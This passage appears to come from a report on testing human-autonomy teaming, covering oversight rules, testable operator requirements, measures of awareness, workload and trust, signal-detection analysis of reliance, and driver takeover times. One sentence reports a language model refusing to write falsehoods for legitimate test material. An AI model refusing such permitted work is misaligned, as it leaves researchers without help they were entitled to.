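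The directive is internal policy, so the department can revise it without a vote in Congress. In March 2026, the Congressional Research Service (2026) listed the January 2023 version as the latest. On 5 June, a presidential memorandum ordered an update within 90 days and yearly reviews after that, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. The deadline fell in early September, so the wording above may have changed. A Senate committee's draft defence bill for 2027 would require by law that personnel "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment", as Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports. The directive already uses that phrase. A statute would make the duty harder to drop, but testers would still have to decide what "appropriate" means.

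Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers "high-risk" AI, such as systems used in hiring or biometric identification. Whoever oversees such a system must be able to understand its abilities and limits, notice when it behaves abnormally, stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. The article covers what the person must understand in more detail than the US interface rule does. It doesn't apply to military systems, and the Act leaves such duties for road vehicles and civil aircraft to those sectors' own rules. Under the original timetable, the article was to apply to uses such as hiring from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying this until December 2027 at the latest, so whether the article already binds a particular system depends on the outcome of that proposal.

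The European Union Aviation Safety Agency classifies AI in aviation by how people and machines divide the work. At level 1, the AI assists a person. Level 2 is teaming, which can be cooperation or collaboration. In cooperation, the AI carries out assigned tasks to support the person's goal. In collaboration, the two share a goal and an understanding of the situation, and may redistribute tasks between them. At level 3, the AI decides and acts by itself, and people may or may not be able to override it. Testers of a collaborating system therefore have to examine shared awareness and changes of role, while for a cooperating system it may be enough to check that the AI completes its tasks and reports back clearly. The levels come from the agency's guidance and are not binding law. In November 2025, the agency began consulting on formal specifications for trustworthy AI.

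A level gives testers a place to start but can hide differences within a task. No single level describes the hose task, in which only the robot could keep its balance, only the operator could recognise the hose, and either could position the hand, though neither did so perfectly. *Beyond Cooperative Robotics*, an earlier paper by Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, the inventors of coactive design, argued that designers should organise their work around how people and machines depend on each other.

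None of these three texts sets a response time or an acceptable error rate, although some rules on handover to a driver do set times. This is understandable in a law that covers both hiring software and medical devices, but a company can't test its product against the official wording alone and has to write more specific requirements.

### From a wish to a testable requirement

Suppose the delivery company's first draft reads, "The operator shall stay aware of the system." Nobody could show that the company had failed to meet this requirement, because it leaves out what the operator must be aware of and by when. Mavridou and colleagues left situation awareness out of their categories because they regard it as an outcome that several kinds of requirement support together. Perceiving a vehicle's status, understanding it and anticipating what comes next may each need separate requirements.

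The *Human-Machine Teaming Systems Engineering Guide* (McDermott, Dominguez and colleagues, 2018) offers a starting point for writing requirements. Published by MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the US government, it contains a long list of generic requirements drawn from research and grouped under ten themes, including observability, predictability and directability. Engineers interview people who know the work, sort their remarks by theme, and then write requirements for their own system. They can't simply copy the list, because McDermott and colleagues never meant all of it to apply to one system, and some entries therefore contradict each other.

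The engineers can start from the list of generic requirements or from the interviews. One requirement on the list is that an operator be able to redirect the automation's tasks. For an automated telescope, McDermott and colleagues turn this into two specific requirements, that the operator can change the scan pattern and that the operator can intervene if the telescope starts to close its dome. Engineers who start from the interviews look for needs that several of the people interviewed share.

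The guide recommends interviewing at least three to five people in each role, for about 90 minutes each. For operators, fleet managers and technicians, that means at least nine interviews. Two of its questions are especially useful here: what information people want from the automation while it works, and when they have been confused about what their system was doing. The guide also advises interviewers to reassure people that autonomy won't replace them. That may put them at ease, but an engineer can rarely promise this.

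Several of the delivery company's operators might report that they have turned to the next call while a vehicle was still waiting for them to release it after roadworks. This problem falls under the guide's generic requirement that automation notify people when its level of automation changes, because their responsibilities may change too. The company could then write, "The console shall notify the operator when a vehicle is waiting for release." Like the earlier requirement to display an alert, this is a technical requirement, and the console could meet it even if nobody read the notification and the vehicle waited for ten minutes.

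To include the operator, the company has to settle five things (the figures are again invented).

**Task.** "Stay aware" describes a state with no clear beginning or end. The company instead requires the operator to do what an aware operator would do, which is release the waiting vehicle if the road ahead is clear and hold it if not. The test has to include both situations so that nobody can pass by guessing.

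"The operator" could mean anyone at the desk, so the company specifies a person who has completed its standard training and worked at least 20 shifts. If it also wants newcomers to do the job alone, it has to test them as well.

**Conditions.** The task is easy for someone with one vehicle and nothing else to do, so the company specifies its normal workload of 12 vehicles and 24 two-minute calls an hour, on the standard console, during the last two hours of a shift.

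**Measure.** The clock starts when the vehicle begins to wait and stops when the operator sends a command. Two supervisors study each staged scene beforehand and agree on the correct command, which is then used to score the operator's.

**Threshold.** If traffic behind the vehicle reaches a junction after 40 seconds and the vehicle needs 10 seconds to pull away, the operator has 30 seconds to decide. The company decides it can accept one late or wrong decision in 20.

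The requirement now reads:

> When a vehicle is waiting for release after roadworks, an operator who has completed standard training and at least 20 shifts shall correctly release or hold it within 30 seconds in at least 95% of cases, while supervising 12 vehicles and handling 24 two-minute calls an hour on the standard console, during the last two hours of a shift.

It is clumsy, but two test teams would run roughly the same test. The company can also find a problem in it before testing anyone. At that workload, calls fill 48 minutes of every hour, so a vehicle that starts waiting at a random moment has an 80% chance of finding the operator busy. If she always finishes her current call first, she'll be free within 30 seconds in only a quarter of those cases. Adding the 20% of cases in which she is already free gives:

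0.20 + 0.80 × 0.25 = 0.40

She could therefore meet the limit in at most 40% of cases, however alert she was. The company has to send the request to a colleague, give her fewer vehicles, change the vehicle so that it doesn't need releasing, or let her release a vehicle in the middle of another call. Meeting the awareness requirement therefore also depends on staffing and software design.

### What the rewriting loses

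The original sentence could not be tested, but it covered more than the new one. An operator who is aware of the system in the everyday sense might notice that a camera picture has frozen or that a vehicle is heading for a street market, and the new requirement covers neither. The company can write more requirements, but only for cases that somebody thinks of. Interviews help less with new kinds of problems because, as McDermott and colleagues acknowledge, the people interviewed know an existing system that may have no autonomy. The company should keep the original sentence as a general aim and add requirements under it as incidents show the need for them.

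The rewritten requirement also covers the operator's behaviour rather than her awareness. She might respond in time because a loud tone sounds whenever a vehicle is waiting, while knowing nothing about the other 11. Engineers may well add such a tone to meet the 30-second limit, and it would then interrupt her other calls. Testers can look for the effect of these interruptions by scoring those calls too. They can also test awareness more directly, such as by pausing a simulation to question the operator, though that has its own difficulties.

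The new requirement is also one-sided, like most of those Mavridou and colleagues collected. It sets a standard for the operator's response to the vehicle but doesn't require the system to detect anything about her. The company could add that if she hasn't opened the waiting vehicle's camera view within 10 seconds, the system shall pass the request to another operator. The system would have to detect whether she had opened the view, but not whether she had understood it. Testers could check the transfer without an operator by leaving the view unopened.

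Finally, a requirement expressed in numbers can leave out its purpose. If an operator handles 20 such vehicles a day, a 95% success rate allows one late or wrong decision a day. A late decision may block a junction, while a wrong one could send a vehicle towards a road worker. Both count equally as failures under the requirement, so the company might set a much stricter limit for wrongly releasing a vehicle than for answering late. McDermott and colleagues describe another format, the user story, which records who wants something and why: "As an operator, I want to know when a vehicle is waiting for me, so that I don't leave it blocking the road." The story is too vague to test, but it is one way to record the reason alongside the limit. If the company later enables its vehicles to pull off the road while they wait, engineers who have the story can see that the 30-second limit may no longer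 be necessary.

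## Measuring awareness, workload and trust

A test of the delivery company's rewritten requirement shows whether an operator correctly releases or holds a waiting vehicle within 30 seconds, but if she fails, it doesn't show why. She may not have known that the vehicle was waiting, she may have had too much to do, or she may have trusted the vehicle to carry on by itself. Testers study these possibilities by measuring her situation awareness, workload and trust. They can't measure any of the three directly, as they can a braking distance, so they infer them from people's answers, behaviour or bodily signs.

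### Freezing the task to test awareness

Many military systems have to maintain or improve their operators' situation awareness, but operational testing has no single standard way to measure it (Mantua, 2023, *Scientific Measurement of Situation Awareness in Operational Testing*). *Measuring Situation Awareness* (Moens, Lydon and colleagues, 2026) found 38 tools in 14 systematic reviews, which together covered at least 477 studies. The tool with the most supporting evidence is Mica Endsley's Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), in which testers stop a simulation without warning and ask the operator what is going on.

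In the delivery company's control room, a test that follows the published protocol would go like this:

1. Testers work out what the operator needs to know and write questions about it. "Which vehicles have stopped?" tests perception, "Why has vehicle 7 stopped?" tests understanding, and "Which vehicle will need help next?" tests anticipation.
2. The operator does three to five practice runs.
3. The test scenario runs for at least three minutes before the first freeze. Freezes then come at random, three to six minutes apart, and at least two or three times in each scenario.
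4. At each freeze the screens go blank. The operator answers about 10 to 15 questions within two minutes, and the simulation resumes.
5. Testers compare her answers with what was really happening and score perception, understanding and anticipation separately.

The screens have to go blank so that the operator can't look up the answers. Separate scores matter because an operator who can list every stopped vehicle but doesn't know which will need her next might still get a good total score. The questions have to be short because asking 15 in two minutes leaves eight seconds for each.

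Endsley reviewed 152 studies that compared conditions in which awareness should differ, such as two displays or two levels of automation. Moens and colleagues report that SAGAT detected the expected difference in 85.5% of them, and in 94% of the 64 studies that used it as intended. Most of the evidence for SAGAT's validity comes from Endsley's own reviews, although these cover work by many other researchers.

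The method has several weaknesses. Testers have to write new questions for each task, so a good record on other tasks doesn't guarantee that the new questions are good. There is also little evidence that the method is reliable. In one study of nursing students, Cronbach's alpha, a measure of how consistently a set of questions measures the same thing, ranged from 0.37 to 0.72, when researchers usually want at least 0.7. Critics also argue that the questions can change what people attend to. An operator who has to state a vehicle's battery level at the first freeze may watch the batteries from then on. None of the 11 studies that looked for harm to performance or workload found any, but that doesn't settle whether the freezes alter awareness itself. Testers also can't use the method on a real street, because they can't freeze the traffic.

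### Measuring awareness without a freeze

The main alternative for live work is the Situation Present Assessment Method (SPAM). The tester asks one question at a time while the task continues and the screens stay on, and records both the answer and how long the operator took to give it. The operator may put off a question until she is ready. An operator who is aware of the situation should either know the answer or know where to look for it.

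However, the operator can postpone questions, so testers may sample her awareness mostly in quiet moments. SPAM scores also correlate with workload, so a slow answer may mean that she was busy rather than unaware. In the reviews that Moens and colleagues examined, SPAM detected expected differences in 64% of studies, and six of 15 studies found that it harmed performance or added to workload. SPAM is often chosen when a freeze would be too disruptive, which is odd given that it can be disruptive too, but it may be the only kind of questioning available in a live control room.

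Rating scales take much less effort to administer. With the Situation Awareness Rating Technique (SART), people rate their own awareness after the task. Most studies have found no significant correlation between these ratings and SAGAT scores. Endsley's explanation is that the ratings reflect confidence and workload. People also tend to rate their awareness higher after a task has gone well, and they can't account for things they failed to notice, such as a waiting vehicle.

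Trained observers can rate awareness from what people do and say, a method hospitals often use with surgical teams. They tend to agree less about awareness than about other skills, probably because awareness isn't visible. Eye tracking shows where the operator looked but not whether she understood what she saw. Four of ten studies that compared eye tracking with SAGAT or a variant of it found a significant correlation.

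These methods seem to measure different things. Salmon's *Measuring Situation Awareness in Complex Systems* compared freeze questions, ratings after the task and interviews during a planning exercise. Only the freeze scores correlated significantly with performance, and none of the methods correlated significantly with each other. The same operator could therefore pass or fail a requirement for "good situation awareness" that doesn't name the method, depending on which method the tester uses.

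### Measuring workload

The best-known workload questionnaire is the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), which researchers at the US space agency developed in the 1980s. After a task, the operator rates six things from 0 to 100: mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration and how poorly she thinks she performed. She then goes through all 15 possible pairs of these and picks the one in each pair that contributed more to her workload. The number of times she picks an item is its weight:

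workload = (sum of each rating × its weight) ÷ 15

Suppose an operator rates mental demand 80, time pressure 70, effort 60, frustration 40, poor performance 30 and physical demand 10, with weights of 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0. Her weighted workload score is 970 ÷ 15, or about 65. Many testers skip the pairwise comparisons and average the six ratings, which gives her about 48. Either version is defensible, but the company can't compare one control room's weighted score with another's plain average.

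A score of 65 also has no fixed meaning, because people use the scale differently and there is no agreed threshold at which work becomes unsafe. A single rating for a whole shift doesn't show brief peaks in workload, such as five minutes in which four vehicles called the operator at once.

Test pilots use scales such as the Bedford scale, which runs from 1, "workload insignificant", to 10, where the pilot abandons the task. Defense Acquisition Magazine (2025) reports that such scales assess the pilot and machine together, because the ratings depend on the pilot's skill, alertness and judgement, and that nobody has yet developed a rating scale specifically for aircraft with AI.

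A secondary task measures how much capacity the operator has left. For example, a device on her wrist buzzes every few seconds, and she presses a button each time. If her presses slow down or stop when the number of vehicles rises from 12 to 16, the vehicles are taking up attention she had to spare before. But the secondary task adds work, and a conscientious operator may neglect a vehicle to answer the buzzer. Testers can reduce this problem by using a task that is already part of the job, such as acknowledging routine messages.

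Physiological measures, such as heart rate, pupil size and brain activity, can track workload from moment to moment without interrupting anyone. But pupils also react to light, emotion affects both eyes and heart, and eye tracking can be uncomfortable with glasses. Moens and colleagues also report that short tasks may end before heart measurements have settled. Some studies use these signals to measure awareness and others use them to measure workload, so a tester can't tell from a faster heartbeat alone which of the two has changed.

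Since none of these measures has a safe limit, the company has to find its own. It could run the release test with 8, 12 and 16 vehicles per operator, record workload each time and note where correct decisions fall below 95%. A workload score would then serve as a warning that an operator is approaching that point. The company would also need a lower limit to guard against boredom.

### Asking people whether they trust a machine

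Researchers usually measure trust with questionnaires, often ones they wrote themselves. *Trust and Trustworthiness from Human-Centered Perspective in HRI* (2025), a review of human-robot interaction research, found that 26.5% of studies used custom questions and 20.6% used validated tools. Another 23.5% combined several kinds of measure, such as questionnaires and observed behaviour.

Validated trust scales measure different things. *Trust in Autonomous Human–Robot Collaboration* (2026) used two of them. On one, people judge the robot's performance, such as the percentage of the time it was reliable. On the other, they report how they felt during the work, such as whether the robot's movements made them uneasy. Both scales were highly consistent, with alphas of 0.89 and 0.95, but a robot that moves jerkily and never makes a mistake could score well on the first and badly on the second.

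Researchers have recently built trust scales for AI that people talk to. *Measuring and identifying factors of individuals' trust in Large Language Models* (2025) distinguishes cognitive trust from emotional trust and finds that the two are moderately correlated. *Revisiting Trust in the Era of Generative AI* (2025) finds four parts: emotional trust, trust in competence, trust in benevolence and integrity, and perceived risk. This four-part structure held across national groups and for both men and women. Overall trust correlated with how often people used generative AI (0.44) and how important they said it was to them (0.59).

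Correlations like these are reasonable evidence that a scale measures trust, but not that people with higher scores use AI well, since someone who uses it every day may accept every wrong answer. The same limit applies to the scale in *A Scale For Value Alignment In Human-AI Interaction* (2026), which measures how far people think an AI shares their values. Scores on its six-item short form correlated at 0.73 with trust and were generally higher when the researchers had designed the AI to match people's values. The scale therefore reflects what people perceive, but an AI could seem to share their values without doing so.

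Questionnaires can also be too coarse to detect change. *Understanding Operator Attitudes Toward AI-Supported Decision Making in Maritime Operations* (2026) gave mariners most of the items from the widely used 12-item Trust in Automation scale after each of two collision-avoidance scenarios, and the scores were almost identical. The paper interprets this as stable trust, which may be right, but a questionnaire at the end of a scenario could also miss trust that fell during a near miss and recovered afterwards.

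Instead of using ratings, testers can infer trust from behaviour. They can count how often an operator approves or overrides the vehicle's proposals, and measure how long she looks at the camera picture before deciding. Unlike ratings, these actions have consequences, but they can have causes other than trust. An operator may approve a path without looking because three other vehicles are waiting, or because her manager complains about delays. If testers record only her approvals, they can mistake an overloaded operator for a trusting one.

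### Why high trust is not a pass mark

A questionnaire measures how much the operator trusts the vehicle. Testers assess the vehicle's trustworthiness separately, by recording how often it is right in conditions such as daylight, rain and roadworks. A trust score of six out of seven might be appropriate for a vehicle that is right 99.9% of the time but dangerous for one that is right 80% of the time.

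The wording of trust questionnaires can lower the scores of people who notice a system's errors. *Uncertainty Awareness and Trust in Explainable AI* (2025) adapted the Trust in Automation scale to ask about an AI's explanations. Agreeing that the explanation "works without mistakes" counts towards trust, and agreeing that "I have to be careful" in using it counts towards mistrust. If the explanations are sometimes wrong, a well-informed person would reject the first statement and accept the second, and so score lower than someone who hadn't noticed the errors. A company that required a high score to pass would be rewarding less observant operators.

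It would also encourage automation bias, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes as the tendency to rely too much on automated output and discount information that contradicts it. Researchers have found this bias in aviation and, with newer AI tools, in medical diagnosis, although its strength varies with the task, the interface and how accountable people are.

A better question is whether operators trust the vehicle as much as its performance warrants. Testers could ask operators what percentage of the vehicle's proposals are right and compare their estimates with the record. This would reveal an operator who thinks 99% are right when only 90% are. But operators also need to recognize which proposals are wrong. An operator who knows that one in ten is wrong, and so rejects one in ten at random, would catch only about a tenth of the wrong ones.

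### Calibrated reliance and two operators

Calibrated reliance means relying on the system when it is right and not when it is wrong. DoD's guidebook *DT&E of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025) lists the related idea of calibrated trust among the areas to test during development, to avoid costly rework. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people distinguish signals from noise, offers a way to measure calibrated reliance.

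Suppose the vehicle proposes paths through roadworks and an operator approves or rejects each one. Testers need two figures. The hit rate, *H*, is the share of wrong proposals that she rejects. The false-alarm rate, *F*, is the share of right proposals that she rejects. The theory assumes that each proposal looks more or less suspicious to her, and that wrong ones look more suspicious on average, though the two groups overlap. Her *sensitivity*, d′, is how far apart the groups are for her. Her *criterion*, c, is how suspicious a proposal has to look before she rejects it:

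d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

Here z converts a rate into a position on a standard bell curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. The formulas assume both groups follow bell curves of equal width. A d′ of zero means she can't tell right from wrong. A high c means she seldom intervenes.

Operator A rejects 60% of wrong proposals and 5% of right ones:

d′ = 0.253 − (−1.645) ≈ 1.90

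c = −½ (0.253 − 1.645) ≈ 0.70

Operator B rejects 80% of wrong proposals and 15% of right ones:

d′ = 0.842 − (−1.036) ≈ 1.88

c = −½ (0.842 − 1.036) ≈ 0.10

They tell right from wrong about equally well, but B is readier to intervene. If the company looked only at errors caught, it would prefer B and might send A for training in how to spot bad paths, which she does as well as B already. Suppose that 100 of every 1,000 proposals are wrong:

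| | Operator A | Operator B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong proposals rejected | 60 of 100 | 80 of 100 |
| Right proposals rejected | 45 of 900 | 135 of 900 |
| Correct decisions | 915 of 1,000 | 845 of 1,000 |

A has higher overall accuracy than B, but so would an operator who approved everything, making 900 correct decisions without catching a single error. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) makes a similar criticism of research on AI assistance. Such research tends to report accuracy and agreement with the AI, so it can miss a change in how much evidence people want before they act.

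Which operator the company should prefer depends on the cost of each kind of mistake. B misses 20 fewer wrong proposals than A but rejects 90 more right ones, so B is the better choice if a miss costs more than 4.5 times as much as a false alarm. Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, give the general rule for the best threshold. If correct decisions carry no extra reward, it comes to:

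β = (share of proposals that are right ÷ share that are wrong) × (cost of a false alarm ÷ cost of a miss)

The best criterion is then c = ln β ÷ d′. If one proposal in ten is wrong, A's criterion is best when a miss is about 2.4 times as bad as a false alarm, and B's when it is about 7.5 times as bad. An operator who intervenes less often than the stakes warrant relies too much on the machine, and one who intervenes more often is needlessly suspicious of it.

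Missing a wrong path past a road crew could kill someone, while a false alarm usually causes a delay of a minute or two. If a miss were 100 times as bad as a false alarm, the best criterion for an operator with a d′ of 1.9 would be about −1.27. The operator would then reject nearly 99% of wrong proposals but also about 62% of right ones, and traffic would hardly move. The company would need to raise d′, for instance by giving operators a clearer picture of the flagger, or make the vehicle wrong less often, because telling operators to be more careful can't solve that problem.

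In practice, people's sensitivity to an AI's mistakes can be much lower than this. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) analysed more than 41,000 decisions from ten datasets on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting deepfakes. When people disagreed with the AI, they adopted its answer 34% of the time when it was right and 20% of the time when it was wrong. Those two averages correspond to a d′ of only about 0.4. Participants were also generally too reluctant to take advice, so automation bias is not the only risk. Explanations from the AI didn't consistently help them tell good advice from bad.

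Comparing such studies requires checking what each counts as a hit. Berger and colleagues count following correct advice, whereas for the two operators a hit is rejecting a wrong proposal. Switching definitions leaves d′ unchanged but reverses the sign of c, so operator A's 0.70 would become −0.70.

Small tests cause another difficulty. If an operator rejects all ten wrong proposals in a test, her hit rate is 100% and d′ is infinite. The usual correction, which Peh and colleagues recommend, adds half a hit and one trial, giving 10.5 ÷ 11, or about 95%. The same perfect record over 20 wrong proposals would give nearly 98%, so her apparent sensitivity depends partly on the length of the test.

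Testers also need wrong outputs to show people. Peh and colleagues, whose institute is developing a commercial test of how well people work with AI, found that their language model refused to state a falsehood when instructed to, so they use a program to insert errors into its drafts. They also include true but surprising statements, because a test that scores only the errors caught rewards people who distrust everything. Their evidence so far comes only from simulated candidates.

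### Combining behaviour, surveys and interviews

The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office published a framework in 2024 for testing how people work with AI. The framework sets out 13 concepts for testers to consider. The office warns testers that surveys alone are not enough to assess these concepts, and advises them to collect behavioural data, survey answers and interviews, and to link all three to the same mission outcome.

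Combining these measures is useful when they are linked to the same event. The delivery company should start from each vehicle that an operator released late or wrongly. The log shows whether she opened the vehicle's camera view. A short questionnaire straight after the scenario records how busy she felt and how sure she was of her decision, and an interviewer replays the recording and asks what she thought was happening. An average workload of 65, an average trust score of 5.8 and a 93% success rate for releasing vehicles would not show whether the failures had anything to do with workload or trust.

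The success rate counts each failure the same way, whatever its cause. If she never opened the view, reported heavy time pressure and says she was still on another call, the company should probably look at staffing. If she opened the view at once, felt sure and says she thought the flagger was waving the vehicle through, the company should look at the camera picture or her training.

Testers need to compare failures with successes, because an operator who felt rushed during every failure may have felt just as rushed the rest of the time. Conflicts between the sources can be informative, as when an operator is confident and wrong. Interviews are limited because people who know how an event ended may reconstruct their reasons to fit the outcome.

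### Can awareness or trust be a pass criterion?

Researchers disagree about how well awareness predicts performance, so it is unclear whether it makes sense to set a pass mark for awareness itself, such as 80% of SAGAT questions answered correctly.

Endsley's review found average correlations of about 0.46 for SAGAT and 0.41 for SPAM. Bakdash, Marusich and colleagues (2020), in *Statistical Significance Filtering Overestimates Effects and Impedes Falsification*, objected that these averages included only results that were statistically significant or nearly so. When they included all 241 correlations from 38 of the papers, the overall average fell from 0.46 to 0.29.

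They also objected to a score that Endsley gave each paper for how well awareness predicted performance. A paper received the top mark if at least one of its results was significant, however many were not. The typical paper had 24 participants and three results. If the true correlation were 0.29, each result would have a 41% chance of being significant. The chance that at least one of three would be, treating them as independent, is:

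1 − (1 − 0.41)³ ≈ 0.79

So about four papers in five would get the top mark even though most individual tests would fail to find the effect.

Endsley selected results on the grounds that not every kind of awareness is relevant to every measure of performance. That is surely true, since knowing a vehicle's battery level shouldn't help an operator judge a flagger's signal. But researchers have to decide which pairs of measures are relevant before they see the results, because choosing them by statistical significance makes the argument circular.

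In a later, broader analysis of 678 results from 77 papers, Bakdash and five colleagues (2021) found an average correlation of 0.26 between awareness and performance. Individual results could plausibly range from −0.15 to 0.60. If both measures follow bell curves, a correlation of 0.26 means that about 58 of every 100 operators in the top half for awareness would also be in the top half for performance, compared with 50 by chance. Even a correlation of 0.46 would raise the figure to only about 65. With a relationship this weak, a pass mark for awareness would reject many operators who perform well and accept many who perform poorly.

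Awareness measures may still be worth using. Unreliable measurement weakens correlations, so the real relationship may be stronger than 0.26. Awareness questions can also provide evidence when failures are rare. A company may wait months for an operator to face a vehicle heading into a street market, but it can ask her any day where each vehicle is going. Sometimes the knowledge itself is required, as when an operator has to state why a vehicle stopped.

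The case for using trust scores is weaker because recent validation studies compare them mainly with other questionnaires and with people's reports of their own AI use, and a higher score isn't always better. Sensitivity and criterion are more promising because they measure the decisions that make up the operator's job. The company could require operators to reject at least 99% of dangerous paths and no more than 10% of safe ones, provided that it bases both limits on the consequences of each kind of error and doesn't plant so many dangerous paths that operators expect them.

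For the release task, the company would do better to keep 95% correct decisions within 30 seconds as the pass criterion. If two consoles meet that criterion, awareness and workload scores could help the company choose between them, since an operator who meets the limit with attention to spare is more likely to cope when a thirteenth vehicle needs attention.

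## Taking over from the machine in time

The delivery company's operator can take 30 seconds to release a waiting vehicle because it has already stopped. A driver whose car reaches the limit of its automation on a motorway has much less time. At 100 km/h the car covers almost 28 metres a second, and the driver may be reading a message when the takeover alert sounds. Handover is the simplest human-autonomy requirement because the only question is whether a person can take control in time.

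### Noticing, understanding, deciding and acting

Suppose a crashed lorry blocks the lane ahead and the car sounds an alarm. The driver has to notice the alarm, understand what is wrong, decide whether to brake or change lanes, and act. The requirement is then:

time available > time to notice + understand + decide + act

This has to hold for nearly all drivers. If the time available only matched the median driver's needs, half of all handovers would fail.

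An example with invented figures shows how much the slower drivers matter. Suppose takeover times follow a log-normal distribution, a lopsided curve with a long tail of slow responses. The median is 4 seconds and the standard deviation of the logarithm is 0.5. The time within which a given share of drivers respond is:

t = 4 × e^(0.5 × z)

Here z is the point on a standard bell curve below which that share of drivers falls. It is 1.645 for 95% of drivers, which gives about 9.1 seconds, and 2.326 for 99%, which gives about 12.8 seconds. An allowance of 10 seconds is more than twice the average of 4.5 seconds, but about 3.3% of drivers would still be too slow, which means about 33 failures a day in a fleet with 1,000 daily handovers.

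The result also depends on when the clock stops. Researchers usually stop it at the driver's first deliberate steering or braking, but the car then needs time to slow down or change lanes. If that takes another two seconds, the failure rate for a 10-second allowance rises to 8.3%:

| Time available | Too slow to begin acting | Too slow if the manoeuvre needs 2 s more |
|---|---|---|
| 7 s | 13.2% | 32.8% |
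| 10 s | 3.3% | 8.3% |
| 15 s | 0.4% | 0.9% |
| 20 s | 0.06% | 0.1% |

Designers could also make drivers faster or more consistent. With 10 seconds available and no extra time for the manoeuvre, cutting the median takeover time from 4 seconds to 3 would reduce failures from 3.3% to 0.8%. Keeping the median at 4 seconds but cutting the log standard deviation to 0.4 would reduce them to 1.1%. But a longer allowance does little for a driver who is asleep. If one driver in 200 is asleep and doesn't wake, the failure rate can't fall below 0.5%, however quickly the others take over.

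Testers can't reliably work out the total takeover time from separate tests of each step. Average times add up, but 99th percentiles generally don't, because the person who is slowest to notice may be quick to decide. The steps also overlap, since drivers often reach for the wheel while they are still looking around. The simplest solution is to time the whole takeover.

### What simulator studies found

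*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) compiles 520 average takeover times from 129 studies with 4,556 participants. The averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with a mean of 2.72 seconds. The longest came from an experiment that gave drivers a 60-second countdown, so they had little reason to hurry.

People generally take over more slowly when they have more time. Within the same study, drivers with a large time allowance took 1.35 seconds longer on average than those with a small one. Designers therefore can't assume that takeover times measured with a 7-second allowance will apply with a 15-second one.

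Holding a phone or other device added 1.33 seconds to the time drivers took to take over. Drivers took over about 1.4 seconds faster after a warning they could hear or feel than after one they could only see, although few studies made that comparison. They were about one second faster on their second takeover. Because 92 of the 129 studies tested the same people under several conditions, the published averages probably understate how long a driver needs for a first real takeover.

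There are other reasons not to use 2.72 seconds as a design figure. Only five of the studies used a real car, and the averages usually excluded drivers who never responded. Zhang and colleagues warn that collision risk depends on the outliers and that their results can't show how much time is safe. They also found a strong correlation (0.82) between the average and the spread, so conditions that slow drivers down also tend to make them less consistent.

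*Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025) examines what happens after the driver responds. In the study, 57 people sat in a simulated car travelling at 100 km/h. While the car drove itself, they did a memory task with three levels of difficulty, tracking the position of a blue box on a screen. After 30 to 60 seconds, the car beeped and prompted them to take over, seven seconds before it would run into a crash ahead. Each person did this nine times, in three densities of traffic.

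Nobody crashed, but denser traffic led to harder braking, sharper steering and smaller safety margins. The memory task also reduced safety margins, though it had no significant effect on how hard people braked or steered. Most drivers wanted more than seven seconds to take over. A driver who took three seconds to respond typically preferred about 8.7 seconds.

Liang and colleagues conclude that drivers do best with five to six seconds left after they regain control, but their experiment does not separate the effect of having more time from differences between drivers. Every driver had seven seconds in total, so those with five or six left had responded within one or two. They may have done better because they were quicker or more alert, and giving a slow driver more time might not produce the same result. Drivers also had at most a minute of automated driving before they were asked to take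 over, so the experiment provides little evidence about drivers who have done nothing for an hour.

*When Context Dominates* (Azimi, Hakiminejad and colleagues, 2026), a simulator study, also found that the situation on the road mattered more than mental distraction. Drivers took over for either a pedestrian or a crashed vehicle while doing nothing else, holding a conversation or doing a memory task. Takeovers for the pedestrian were longer and more variable, probably because a pedestrian can move. The secondary tasks had smaller effects on how people controlled the car. This is consistent with the earlier finding about phones, because talking and remembering leave a driver's hands free. Because takeovers differed between the two hazards, a company can't test with a stationary obstacle alone and apply the result to every hazard.

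Researchers have not agreed on how much time a system should give a driver to take over. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025) reviewed 100 articles and listed examples of recommended times ranging from 5 to 15 seconds. Drivers may treat a very early takeover request as a false alarm. The review recommends predicting each driver's takeover time and adding a margin, but the prediction would have to be good for the slowest drivers, whose times are the hardest to predict.

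### Regaining the controls before understanding the situation

A driver can take the wheel without knowing why the alarm sounded. According to the review, two studies found that the time drivers need to get physically ready varies little between scenarios, perhaps because the movement is a reflex. In an early experiment, drivers given seven seconds to take over still had poor situation awareness. Zhang and colleagues also note that in several studies, drivers who were short of time responded quickly but dangerously, braking or steering sharply.

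If a test stops timing when the driver touches the wheel, the quickest driver may be the one who swerves into the next lane without checking it. Testers also need to record what happens next, including how hard the driver brakes and the smallest *time to collision*, which is how long the car would take to hit the vehicle ahead if neither changed speed. They can use the awareness measures described earlier to find out what the driver knew when she acted.

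There is a similar delay on real roads between taking control and restoring safety. Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, reviewed 6,206 takeovers from driver-assistance systems, which steer and control speed while the driver watches the road. In 2,031 of these, the car was closing on the vehicle ahead when the assistance switched off. In 78.5% of those cases, the shortest time to collision was lower in the five seconds after the switch-off than in the five seconds before. When drivers braked, the average time to collision reached its minimum about 1.2 seconds after the switch-off.

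These drivers were supposed to be watching already, and many started to brake or steer before the assistance switched off. The figures show that the moment of transfer is too early to judge whether a takeover has succeeded. The study doesn't show that the takeovers made driving more dangerous, though, because a closing gap usually keeps closing until someone brakes hard enough, and nobody knows what the assistance would have done if it had stayed on.

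### Ten seconds in the UN's rules

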